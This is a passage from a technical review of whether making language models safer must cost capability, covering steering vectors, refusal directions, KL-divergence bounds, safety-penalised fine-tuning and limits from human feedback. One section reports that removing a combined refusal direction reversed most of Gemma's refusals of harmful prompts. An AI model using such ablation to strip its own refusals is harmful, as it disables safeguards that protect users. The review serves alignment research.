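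In a related experiment from *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), adding a fixed vector that made Qwen2.5-7B more sycophantic raised the success rate of attacks by 10.6 points. The experimenters then averaged the directions that had reduced safety for three other behaviours and removed this average from the sycophancy vector. The modified vector still made the model more sycophantic but raised the attack success rate by only 4.7 points, so more than half of the original increase was unnecessary for producing sycophancy.

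Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found much more overlap in the model's parameters. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its aligned version and extracted the main directions of the change. They then took updates from harmful training and from mathematics training, and kept only the part of each that lay in these directions. Both kinds of update were more effective than when an equally large random part was kept. If the directions were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have depended on them more than the mathematics updates did.

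Ponkshe and colleagues next trained models on a mix of mathematics data and harmful examples, with harmful examples making up one fifth of the mix, and removed these directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. They concluded that linear filters of this kind are unlikely to suppress harm without a similar loss of usefulness.

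This is evidence against using filtering to separate safety from capability with little capability loss, but it applies only to the filters they tried. Their directions are also in parameter space, while Young's angle is between directions in representation space. The same parameters can produce representations that a small penalty keeps separate, so the result is compatible with the small cosine that Zhu and colleagues found.

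### More than one direction for refusal

Young justifies using a single safety direction by citing Arditi and colleagues' finding on refusal. Pan and colleagues later found a more complicated structure in Llama 3 8B, with a dominant direction that governed refusal and several smaller ones for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories (*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, 2025).

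*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, while others concerned incomplete questions or requests for things the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but some pairs were almost perpendicular.

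The angle α therefore depends on which refusals the experimenter uses to find v. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60° apart. If a capability is at 90° to one of them, its angle with the other could be anywhere from 30° to 150°, and the forced loss could be zero or large.

The directions had surprisingly similar effects on whether the model refused. When Joad and colleagues strengthened any one of the 11 in Gemma, the model refused 92 to 100% of harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. For example, directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and directions from crime prompts produced moral judgments. A common set of internal features seems to underlie all the directions. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts,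 while removing any single direction reversed at most 14%.

A single direction may therefore describe the tendency to refuse reasonably well, but it describes safety poorly, because safety requires refusing the right requests. By design, Gemma was right on half of the test prompts before the intervention, and it was right on about half afterwards. Yet the projection onto v had risen a great deal, which would count as a large safety gain in Young's model.

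A model can also recognise a harmful request without refusing it. After reasoning training, Zhu and colleagues' models refused far fewer harmful requests, but a simple classifier could still identify such requests from the models' representations with 98% accuracy. A theory with one safety direction cannot distinguish a change in recognition from a change in refusal.

### Small shifts and averages

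Young's formulas replace every score with a straight-line approximation around the starting model. Large shifts away from that model can change the safety and capability directions. Young suggests that even then, the predicted trade-off may be a lower bound on the difficulty. That is true if both scores are concave, meaning that they curve downwards in every direction, because a straight line then overstates the safety gained and understates the capability lost. Benchmark scores are not necessarily concave. For instance, a score that has fallen to chance has almost no room to fall further.

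The angle also depends on how we measure length. Shifts of equal length change the KL divergence more in some directions than in others, so the shifts within the budget form an ellipsoid rather than a sphere. Young rescales the space to turn the ellipsoid into a sphere and measures the angle there. The formulas still hold, but the rescaling can turn an angle of 80° into one above 90°, so a cosine computed without rescaling may have the wrong sign. Zhu and colleagues also rescaled the space, but they did it to remove correlations common to the model's activations, and that rescaling may not give the same angle as Young's.

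Training changes the model's parameters, and the resulting shift differs from one input to the next. Young uses the average shift, which misses further losses. The average suits benchmark scores but not attacks, because an attacker needs only one badly protected prompt. Young expects the tax for safety under attack to be higher.

The straight-line approximation fails if the starting model's capability score is already at its maximum. A capability direction is the direction in which a score rises fastest, and at a maximum the score rises in no direction, so no capability direction exists. The loss from a small shift then grows with the square of the shift's length. Pretraining does not maximise every benchmark score, but the closer a model comes to the maximum for some capability, the less useful the angle α is for estimating the tax on it.

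## Steering vectors: linear safety gain and quadratic capability loss

Quadratic capability loss also appears in work on steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour while it runs. The experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's representation at one or more layers, without changing its parameters. To find the vector, they usually feed the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a harmful and a harmless request, and compare the resulting representations. Before adding the vector, they multiply it by a number r, the steering strength. A negative r steers the model in the opposite direction.

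Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved that for small steering strength r, safety increases linearly with r while capability decreases quadratically. They concluded that weak steering is worthwhile because the safety gain exceeds the capability loss.

### The bound on behaviour

Wolf and colleagues label each possible answer to a request as aligned (+1) or misaligned (−1). The expected behaviour B is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it ranges from −1 to +1. A model that refuses a harmful request one time in four has a B of −0.5. They measure capability as the probability that the model correctly answers a question unrelated to the behaviour. The main theorems cover answers that are one token (a word or part of a word) long.

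A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and picks each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Steering moves the final representation, which changes every logit. Wolf and colleagues assume that aligned and misaligned answers are linearly separable along the direction of this movement, meaning that each unit of movement raises the logit of every aligned answer by at least Δ more than that of any misaligned answer. They also assume that the final representation moves by λ for each unit of r, which held approximately for small r in their measurements.

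Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least exp(Δλr). Theorem 1 states the result as

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh(B₀)),

where B₀ is the behaviour without steering. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1 that is almost straight in the middle, hence the "linear" gain.

The theorem has Δλr where the proof in the appendix ends with Δλr/2, and the proof's version is correct. If B₀ is −0.5 and Δλr is 2, the guaranteed behaviour is 0.42, compared with 0.90 from the formula as stated. The curve has the same shape, but guaranteeing a given level of behaviour takes twice as much steering.

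### The bound on correct answers

For questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering randomly raises or lowers the logits of the likely answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and two wrong answers with probability 0.05 each. Steering raises one wrong answer's logit by 1 relative to the right answer and lowers the other's by 1. Before rescaling, their probabilities become 0.136 and 0.018, so the first gains more than the second loses. After all three probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the right answer's probability falls to 0.854.

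Theorem 2 generalises this. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, then

P(r) ≤ P₀ / ( P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε) · (1 + λ²σ²β²r²/2) ).

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Movement of the final representation per unit of steering strength |
| σ | Standard deviation of the random pushes on the logits, per unit of that movement |
| β | Average distance, in units of σ, that steering moves wrong answers away from the correct one (the smaller of the averages for those moving up and those moving down) |
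| ε | Total probability of the tokens outside the N most likely ones |
| α | Share of the wrong answers' probability that lies on the smaller side, up or down |

The constants α and ε determine how tight the bound is, and ideally α would be 1 and ε would be 0. In that case, if P₀ is 0.9 and the quadratic term λ²σ²β²r²/2 is 0.5, the probability of a correct answer is at most 0.857. Halving the steering strength cuts the quadratic term to 0.125 and raises the limit to 0.889, so the guaranteed loss falls from 4.3 percentage points to 1.1.

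However, α is at most one half by definition. At one half, the limit in this example is 0.923, which is higher than the accuracy without steering, so the theorem doesn't establish any loss. It can establish a loss only once the quadratic term exceeds 1. The limit is loose because the proof handles lopsided cases crudely. The ideal formula is valid when the pushes on the wrong answers balance exactly, as they do in the example with three answers.

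The theorem also holds only with probability 1 − 2/N. It excludes questions on which steering pushes the correct answer more than all its likely rivals, or less than all of them. With four options, these make up half of all questions. On a quarter of all questions, steering pushes the correct answer the most and makes it more likely.

### Do the two theorems give a minimum tax?

To get a lower bound on the tax, we would need to show that every steering vector that raises behaviour to some level B also loses at least a certain amount of accuracy. Theorem 2 helps because it gives a loss for a given strength, but Theorem 1 only gives a strength that is enough to reach B, and a weaker push might reach it too. If Theorem 1 guarantees the desired behaviour at r = 4 but the model gets there at r = 1, the quadratic term is only a sixteenth of its value at r = 4.

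Wolf and colleagues do not prove an upper bound on behaviour, which would show how much steering is needed. Their appendices extend Theorem 1 to imperfect separation, graded behaviour scores and longer answers, but these results are all lower bounds. One figure caption calls the Theorem 1 curve an upper bound, apparently by mistake.

We can get an upper bound by turning the proof around. Let D be the largest difference, per unit of movement, between the pushes on an aligned and a misaligned answer, just as Δ is the smallest. Steering then multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at most exp(Dλr), so

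B(r) ≤ tanh(Dλr/2 + arctanh(B₀)).

Raising B from −0.5 to +0.5 multiplies the odds by nine, so Dλr must be at least log 9, about 2.2. If λ is the same for harmful requests and exam questions, the quadratic term is at least ½(2.2σβ/D)². Under the ideal version of Theorem 2, an accuracy of 90% must fall by 5.1 points when σβ/D is 0.5, but by only 0.2 points when it is 0.1.

The completed argument therefore bounds the loss for one vector whose side effects we have already measured. The minimum tax T(s) over all steering vectors depends on the smallest σβ/D that any vector can achieve, and Wolf and colleagues give no lower limit for it. A perfect vector would change only the answers to harmful requests, so σ would be zero. Theorem 2 excludes this case by assuming that σ is positive.

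The bound doesn't cover fine-tuning either. Wolf and colleagues show that one small step of preference training is equivalent to steering with a strength equal to the step size. But they point out that training takes many steps on several behaviours at once, so its side effects need not be random. They think fine-tuning may therefore preserve helpfulness better than steering does.

### Wolf and colleagues' experiments

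The main experiments used Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained version to be less harmful and less racist, and the chat version, which had already been through RLHF, to be more so. They built each vector from 128 pairs of texts and tested behaviour on 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements.

Behaviour followed an S-shaped curve in all four cases, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn it from negative to positive. The fitted values of Δλ ranged from 0.5 to 3, while direct measurements of the logits gave 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues attribute the gap to measuring separation over the whole range of r, although behaviour changes mostly in a narrow part of it. If they fitted the formula as stated, restoring the missing factor of one half would double the fitted values and widen the gap.

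The S-shape is also weaker evidence for Theorem 1 than it looks. In the tests with harmful instructions, the model always chose its most likely next token, so its response to any one instruction changed abruptly at some steering strength. The average curve slopes because the responses to different instructions changed at different strengths.

The capability test used 100 questions from each of three subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The probability of the correct answer peaked near r = 0, fell roughly like a parabola and levelled off near the 25% expected from guessing. The fitted values of λσβ were between 0.33 and 0.66, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 from direct measurement. If λσβ is 0.4, a steering strength of 2.5 gives a quadratic term of 0.5, as in the earlier example, where the theorem with α at one half doesn't establish any loss. The measured parabola is therefore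 better evidence of a loss than the theorem is.

Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also peaked near zero steering. The extension of Theorem 2 to whole answers hardly applies there, since for an answer of k tokens it holds with probability at least 1 − 2k/N. With ten likely tokens at each step, that is no guarantee at all for answers of five tokens or more. (One can still apply the theorem to a single token of the answer, which gives a looser bound.)

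### Later work on the shape of the loss

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. It derives a formula for the probability of the steered concept, again based on tanh. Because the formula is exact, it shows how much steering is needed as well as how much is enough, at least in this model.

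The measure of capability is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a small steering strength r, cross-entropy rises by ½Vr², where V measures how unevenly the steering vector shifts the scores of the tokens the model might produce. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model already minimizes cross-entropy.

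Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance. In their model, so does any method that changes the predictions, since no other predictions fit the training data as well. But they measure performance by cross-entropy, which gets worse even when the predictions change as intended. If the training data contain racist jokes, a model that stops predicting them has a higher cross-entropy, though few users would call it less capable.

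In tests on eleven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, cross-entropy followed a U-shape around zero steering strength, then flattened out as steering grew stronger. Language models rescale their final representation before computing the logits, so a very large steering vector outweighs the prompt, and steering further changes little. The quadratic law therefore holds only near zero steering. MMLU scores also fell when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards "evil".

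In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to results from two models, with 7B and 9B parameters, and found that the models' ability to produce sensible answers usually peaked near zero steering. Their formula allows the peak to be slightly off zero, in which case a small push toward it improves the answers and a push the other way causes a linear loss. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but they have separate parameters for positive and negative steering, so a good fit doesn't show whether the loss starts out quadratic. The same pattern appeared when they scaled small weight updates instead of adding vectors.

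Xu and colleagues also found that the vector's training method matters. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, vectors from two existing methods had equally strong effects, 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 2, but their combined scores for effect, following instructions and fluency were 1.45 and 1.56. A vector trained with Xu and colleagues' own method scored 1.85 for effect and 1.65 overall, so some of the loss with the older vectors was probably avoidable.

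Xu and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because strong steering pushes representations out of the region the model learned to handle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports this with simple tasks such as counting days of the week. Moving representations along a curve fitted to the model's usual activations gave more natural outputs than moving them in a straight line. A bound on the capability lost by adding vectors may therefore not hold for steering along curved paths.

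Increasing the steering strength can eventually weaken the intended effect. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), most personality traits peaked at low or moderate steering strengths and then weakened, while coherence and relevance kept falling. Past the peak, more steering reduces capability without strengthening the trait. The curve in Theorem 1 always rises, so it cannot describe this decline.

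### Whether the side effects are random

Wolf and colleagues tested their assumption on the ten most likely answers to each MMLU question. The changes in these answers' logits, relative to the correct answer's, followed a roughly normal distribution whose spread grew in proportion to r. But this distribution pools many questions, so a vector could still have predictable effects on particular subjects or skills.

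More recent results suggest that it often does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that some steering gains disappeared or became losses when the experimenters reversed the vector. Random pushes with no average direction would do about the same damage either way. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes 67 behaviours and recorded each effect as a positive or negative slope. A slope is a linear effect, which can outweigh a quadratic one when r is small. If the affected behaviour is a useful skill, the slope may be a gain or a loss depending on the vector, as with the sign of the cosine in Young's model.

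Steering still often lowers performance on unrelated tasks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening internal refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. When the evaluation counted a broad range of side effects, no steering method had a consistently better trade-off than asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

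### Steering only some inputs

The combined bound assumes that the model is steered the same way on harmful requests and exam questions. Conditional steering removes this assumption by checking the input first. One such method, CAST, compares the model's activations with a threshold and adds a refusal vector only if they fall on the harmful side. *PatchBench* (2026) describes tuning this threshold to separate harmful prompts from benign ones as well as possible. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead learns a steering vector that depends on the input and is close to zero for benign prompts. In its tests, activations on benign prompts stayed largely unchanged, while those on harmful prompts moved towards refusal.

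*SteeringSafety* (2025) compared methods on three models and found that conditional steering often had similar effects on the target behaviour with fewer side effects. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead varies the strength continuously, steering strongly only where it detects undesired content. It reports less toxic text and better retained performance than CAST or AlphaSteer. *GAPS* (2026) also decides separately for each component of the representation whether to steer it. Under the same limit on capability loss, dynamic scaling alone cut the toxicity rate of Google's Gemma 3 from 6.52% to 3.52%, while adding component selection cut it to 0.48%, about twice the reduction.

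If a gate mistakenly steers 2% of harmless questions, the 4.3-point loss in the earlier example shrinks to less than 0.1 points on average. But if the vector makes the model refuse, each mistake loses the whole answer. The gate then acts as a refusal rule, so the overlap between harmful and harmless requests sets a lower bound on its errors, however well the vector works.

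## Four results that limit alignment without bounding capability loss from below

Researchers have also proved limits on alignment that apply to far more methods than steering. They concern how far a model must move from its starting point, the most it can lose, how well it can learn what people want, and how rare safe models are. None implies a minimum loss of capability without further assumptions.

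### The KL divergence needed for a reward gain

In RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the trained model π close to the starting model π₀. The reward r(y) could be a reward model's safety score for answer y. Any training method that raises the average reward by s must produce at least a certain KL divergence between π and π₀.

The result requires the reward to be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. The reward has sub-Gaussian parameter σ if, for every number t,

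log E₀[exp(t(r − E₀[r]))] ≤ t²σ²/2,

where E₀ is the average over the starting model's answers. A normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. A reward that stays within an interval of length w meets it with σ = w/2.

The proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function f of the answers:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log E₀[exp(f)].

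It holds because the right side minus the left side is itself a KL divergence, from π to the distribution proportional to π₀·exp(f), and KL divergences are never negative. Setting f to t(r − E₀[r]) turns the left side into ts, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term, so

ts ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + t²σ²/2.

This is true for every t. The choice t = s/σ² gives the strongest result:

KL(π‖π₀) ≥ s²/(2σ²).

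Doubling the reward gain therefore quadruples the minimum divergence.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applied this inequality to language models and pointed out that no algorithm can exceed the bound. Best-of-n, for example, samples n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Under mild conditions, its KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 that is 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), so the gain cannot exceed 1.92σ. With a normally distributed reward, the actual gain is about 1.77σ. The limit is looser if very high rewards are more common than under a normal distribution.

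Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact reward gain for a model π that maximises reward minus κ times its KL divergence from the original model π₀. The gain equals κ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π). They also estimated the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence for Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit at every KL divergence they tested. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, gained much less reward for the same divergence.

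### What movement does to capability

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe KL divergence as a proxy for how much of its general capability a model keeps. Pinsker's inequality gives some support for this. It limits the total variation distance between the two models' answers:

TV(π, π₀) ≤ √(KL(π‖π₀)/2).

Suppose σ is 1 and the developer wants a reward gain of 0.4. The KL divergence must then be at least 0.4²/2, or 0.08 nats. At exactly 0.08 nats, the total variation distance is at most √0.04, or 0.2. The average of a score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the total variation distance, so an average capability score in that range, measured on the same answers, can change by at most 0.2.

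That is an upper limit on the change, which can be in either direction. If the reward is normally distributed, some model achieves the gain at exactly the minimum divergence, so T(s) is at most s/(2σ) when the class includes that model. Pinsker's inequality therefore gives an upper bound on the tax but no lower bound, because a model can change a lot without getting worse at anything we measure. For example, it may change only its answers to harmful requests and leave its answers to exam questions unchanged.

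Even when one answer counts towards both scores, the effect depends on which answers the starting model tends to give. Suppose two models answer the same question, and each answer is either correct or wrong, and either safe or unsafe. Training triples the weight of every safe answer relative to every unsafe one.

| Answer | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after | Model B, another way |
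|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 40% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Safe and wrong | 10% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Unsafe and correct | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Unsafe and wrong | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| All safe answers | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| All correct answers | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0.13 | | 0.13 | 0.22 |

A and B gain the same amount of safety at the same KL divergence, but A's accuracy rises by 10 points and B's falls by 10. This is because A's safe answers were more often correct than its unsafe ones, while B's were less often correct. The last column shows that B could have become safer without losing any accuracy, at a larger KL divergence from its starting point.

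Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general formula for this effect. If c is any second score, the KL-penalised optimum changes its average by

Cov₀( c, exp(r/κ) / E₀[exp(r/κ)] ),

the covariance, over the starting model's answers, between c and the factor by which training changes each answer's probability. They use the formula to study imperfect reward models, but c can just as well be a capability score. A developer could then estimate the capability change from the starting model's own answers before training anything.

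The formula can also give a true minimum tax for a narrow class. Reweighting the safe answers uses the least divergence possible for its safety gain, so if B's divergence is limited to 0.13 nats, it must lose the 10 points. Allowing larger changes removes the loss, as with Young's budget B. The KL–reward inequality alone does not reveal this loss, because it gives the same number for both models.

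### Fine-tuning with a safety penalty or a distance limit

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model on a task such as programming, and this can weaken its safety even when the task data are harmless. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed two ways to prevent this.

They define the safety gap G_s as the model's average loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any model could have there. As before, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target answer. The capability gap G_f is the same quantity for the task data. A capability gap of zero means the model matches the task's target answers as well as any model could, so the gap is measured from C*, the best obtainable model, rather than from the starting model.

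The first strategy adds a safety penalty and minimises

(loss on task data) + λ · (loss on proxy safety data).

The developer uses proxy data because the original safety data may not be public. Theorem 1 states that the safety gap is at most a constant times

1/λ + TV(D̂, D) + E[TV(μ̂, μ)] + E[KL(μ‖μ̂)].

Here D and D̂ are the distributions of prompts in the original and proxy safety data, μ and μ̂ are the distributions of their target answers, and the averages are over the original prompts. A stronger penalty or a more similar proxy lowers this limit. The proof requires that the model never assign an answer a probability extremely close to zero, but the formal assumption, an upper limit on log-probabilities, does not guarantee this.

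Theorem 2 limits the capability gap:

G_f ≤ λ · Σ D̂(x) · KL(μ̂(x)‖μ_f(x)),

where μ_f is the distribution of target answers for the task and the sum covers only prompts that occur in both the proxy safety data and the task data. If those prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, the two sets of target answers differ there by a KL divergence of 2, and λ is 0.5, then the capability gap is at most 0.1.

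To prove this, Chen and colleagues imagine a composite model that gives the task's target answers to every task prompt and the safety data's target answers to every other prompt. This model has no capability gap, and it falls short on the safety data only on prompts that appear in both datasets. The trained model minimises the combined loss, so its combined loss is no higher than the composite's. The trained model's capability gap is therefore at most λ times the composite's shortfall on the safety data.

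If the two datasets share no prompts, the sum and the capability gap are both zero. The composite model then has the lowest possible loss on both datasets, and any model that minimises the combined loss must match it. Under these assumptions, the minimum tax is zero for every safety level that training on the proxy data can reach. If the datasets share a prompt but give different answers to it, one model cannot match both, as with the ambiguous requests considered earlier. Even then, Theorem 2 gives only an upper bound on the capability gap.

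The proof needs one set of parameters that can produce the composite model, but Chen and colleagues make only the weaker assumption that the model can learn each target distribution. For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable number, the probability of answering "yes", which it uses for every prompt and which can range from 0.01 to 0.99. The target is 0.99 on the task prompts and 0.01 on the safety prompts, and the two sets of prompts don't overlap. The model can learn either target but not both. With λ = 1 it settles on 0.5 and has a capability gap of 0.64, although the gap should be zero under Theorem 2. A large language model has far more capacity, but it still needs enough to learn both targets at once.

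The second strategy uses no safety data. It fine-tunes on the task but keeps the parameters within a distance ε of the aligned model's. Theorem 3 assumes that the safety loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, which gives

G_s ≤ G_s(aligned model) + Lε.

Theorem 4 concerns the improvement on the task. If g is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model and L′ limits how quickly that gradient changes, then

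G_f ≤ G_f(aligned model) − ‖g‖²/(2L′).

The proof uses one downhill step of length ‖g‖/L′, so it works only if ε is at least that large. With ‖g‖ = 2 and L′ = 4, the theorem guarantees an improvement of 0.5, which requires an ε of at least 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the same argument guarantees only 0.18. If ε is zero, the model cannot change, yet the formula as stated still gives an improvement.

All four theorems give an upper bound on a gap. Raising λ lowers the bound on the safety gap in Theorem 1 and raises the bound on the capability gap in Theorem 2. This doesn't establish a trade-off, because the capability gap itself can stay at zero while its upper bound rises. A lower bound on the tax would require a proof that the capability gap is at least a certain size.

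### Experiments with Llama-2-7B

Chen and colleagues tested the theorems on Meta's Llama-2-7B. They first trained the model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then fine-tuned about 8.4 million of the model's parameters on other datasets of 20,000 examples each.

Proxy data more similar to Orca left a smaller safety gap, as Theorem 1 suggests. Two of the proxies, Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4, contain the same prompts, but an older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers and GPT-4 wrote Alpaca-GPT-4's. At every positive λ, Alpaca-GPT-4 left a smaller gap than Alpaca. Using Orca itself left the smallest gap.

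With Orca as the proxy, Chen and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that a smaller capability gap came with a larger safety gap. Fine-tuning on Commitpackft, a set of requests to change computer code, produced the smallest capability gap, which they attribute to the small overlap between Commitpackft and Orca's general prompts. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose prompts are more like Orca's, produced a larger capability gap.

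However, overlap in Theorem 2 means identical prompts, and two datasets can cover similar subjects without sharing any prompts. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as how predictable their answers are. Some of the loss may come from fine-tuning so few parameters, which could make the composite model unreachable. A different fine-tuning method might avoid that part.

The distance limit kept the safety gap small but left a larger capability gap than the safety penalty did. The experiments measured how well the model still fitted Orca's summaries and reasoning problems, not refusals or harmful answers, so they are evidence about forgetting in general more than about safety.

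### Limited human feedback

People who rate a model's answers can convey only limited information about what they want. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a channel with two stages. People first turn their values into a judgment, then express the judgment as a rating or a comment. Each stage has a limit on how much information it can carry, and the capacity C is the smaller of the two limits, averaged over contexts. We can measure C in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities.

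Suppose people might want any of M equally likely things, each calling for a different action, and acting on the wrong one costs at least D on a scale from 0 to 1. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can identify the right possibility from the feedback. Cao uses it to prove that

average cost ≥ D · (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

whenever the right side is positive. With 1,024 possibilities, log₂ M is 10. If the feedback carries 4 bits and every mistake has a cost of 1, the average cost is at least 0.5. Lowering that minimum to 0.1 would require at least 8 bits.

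Cao emphasises that the bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so collecting more labels cannot overcome it. But in the model, each example concerns a newly drawn target, and the learner gets only one piece of feedback about the target it has to serve. A developer could instead ask many people about the same question. Three independent answers of 4 bits each can carry up to 12 bits about one target, and the lower bound in the example then disappears. The limit would still hold if everyone made the same mistake each time, since further answers would add no information.

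Cao also gives an upper bound on the same quantity. This upper bound depends on how much the learned model adapts to its training data, which feedback capacity limits on average. The quantity can never exceed 1, but if training uses all the information that the limit allows, the upper bound is above 1 for any capacity greater than about 2.9 bits. In the 4-bit example, the upper bound is therefore informative only if training uses much less information than the limit allows.

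Cao writes that the lower bound "helps interpret the empirical alignment tax as an information constraint". This is an interpretation, because the only loss in the theorem is the mismatch between what people want and what the model does, and the theorem does not compare the model with a less aligned but more capable one. In terms of T(s), the theorem shows that some safety gains may be impossible, which would make the tax for them infinite. The tax for smaller gains could still be zero.

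Cao's argument would give a lower bound on capability error if the same feedback had to teach the model both which requests to refuse and how to do its job, and these two targets were independent. The amounts of information the feedback carries about each target would then add up to at most C. Suppose each target has 256 possibilities, C is 12 bits, and every mistake counts as a loss of 1. Keeping the safety error to 10% takes at least 6.2 bits. That leaves at most 5.8 bits for the job, so the capability error must be at least 15%.

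This argument is valid, but the assumption is hard to defend for current language models. They learn most of their capabilities from pretraining text, and developers can train them in mathematics and programming with automatic checks. Neither takes up the attention of the people who judge safety. The assumption is more plausible for a skill such as giving tactful advice, where both the safety and the quality of an answer depend on human judgment.

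### The rarity of safe policies

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe policies become a vanishing fraction of all policies as AI systems become more expressive. With m yes-or-no input variables, there are 2^m possible inputs and 2^(2^m) policies that answer each of them with yes or no. If exactly one policy is safe, the safe fraction is

2^(−2^m),

which is 1 in 65,536 when m is 4 and about 1 in 10^308 when m is 10. (Yao's formal definition instead takes m as the number of inputs, which would make the fraction 2^(−m).)

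This inequality limits the chance of finding a safe policy by choosing policies at random, which is not how training works. For m = 4, exactly one of the 65,536 policies correctly classifies every four-digit binary number by whether it is divisible by three, but a programmer can write that policy as a table with 16 entries. Useful policies are rare for the same reason that safe ones are, yet developers routinely find useful ones.

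The assumption that only one policy is safe also makes it impossible to measure capability. Suppose instead that 4 of the 16 inputs are harmful requests, and that safety fixes only the answers to those. One policy in 16 is then safe, and the 4,096 safe policies include every possible way to answer the other 12 inputs. The most capable safe policy answers all 12 correctly, so the tax is zero. Adding more harmful inputs would make safe policies rarer, but the tax would still be zero.

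Yao also claims that, for a common type of neural network, the parameter settings that make it robustly safe have zero volume, but the proof does not support this. The proof defines a network's safety margin as the distance between the inputs and the network's decision boundary, and a network is safe if its margin is at least ε. The margin changes continuously with the parameters, so if a network's margin is above ε, every network close enough to it also has a margin above ε, and these networks fill a positive volume. For example, if a model acts unsafely on any input above a threshold w, and all inputs lie between 0 and 1, then every w greater than 1.1 is safe with a margin of at least 0.1, and these values form a half-line.

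In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. That threshold is a looser definition of safety than the theorem's, but under it, random guessing would find a safe policy about once in 270 tries.

Training could succeed even if the safe set had zero volume. A model with two parameters, x and y, that minimises (x − y)² will end up on the line x = y, which has no area. Yao argues that a typical training path would miss such a set, but the argument relies on a theorem about paths that have no particular relation to their target. Training on a safety loss is different because the loss pulls the path towards the safe set.

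Yao also proves that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in the worst case. Proving safety could therefore take a lot of computation, but this does not make a safe model less capable.

### Opposed gradients

Yao's Theorem 5.10 does concern the relation between safety and capability. It states that in regions of high capability, the gradients of capability and safety are "generally anti-aligned", so training for one works against the other. If this held in a strong enough form, it could lead to a lower bound on the tax.

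According to the proof sketch, capability comes from learning broad patterns, while safety depends on sharp and arbitrary exceptions. Training that smooths over exceptions to learn the patterns would therefore erode safety. This plausibly explains how some fine-tuning damages refusals, but the sketch does not define the two scores, identify the regions of high capability, or calculate an angle between the gradients. Capability also depends on exceptions, such as irregular verbs and single characters that make a program fail, and some safety rules are broad, such as not helping people hurt others.

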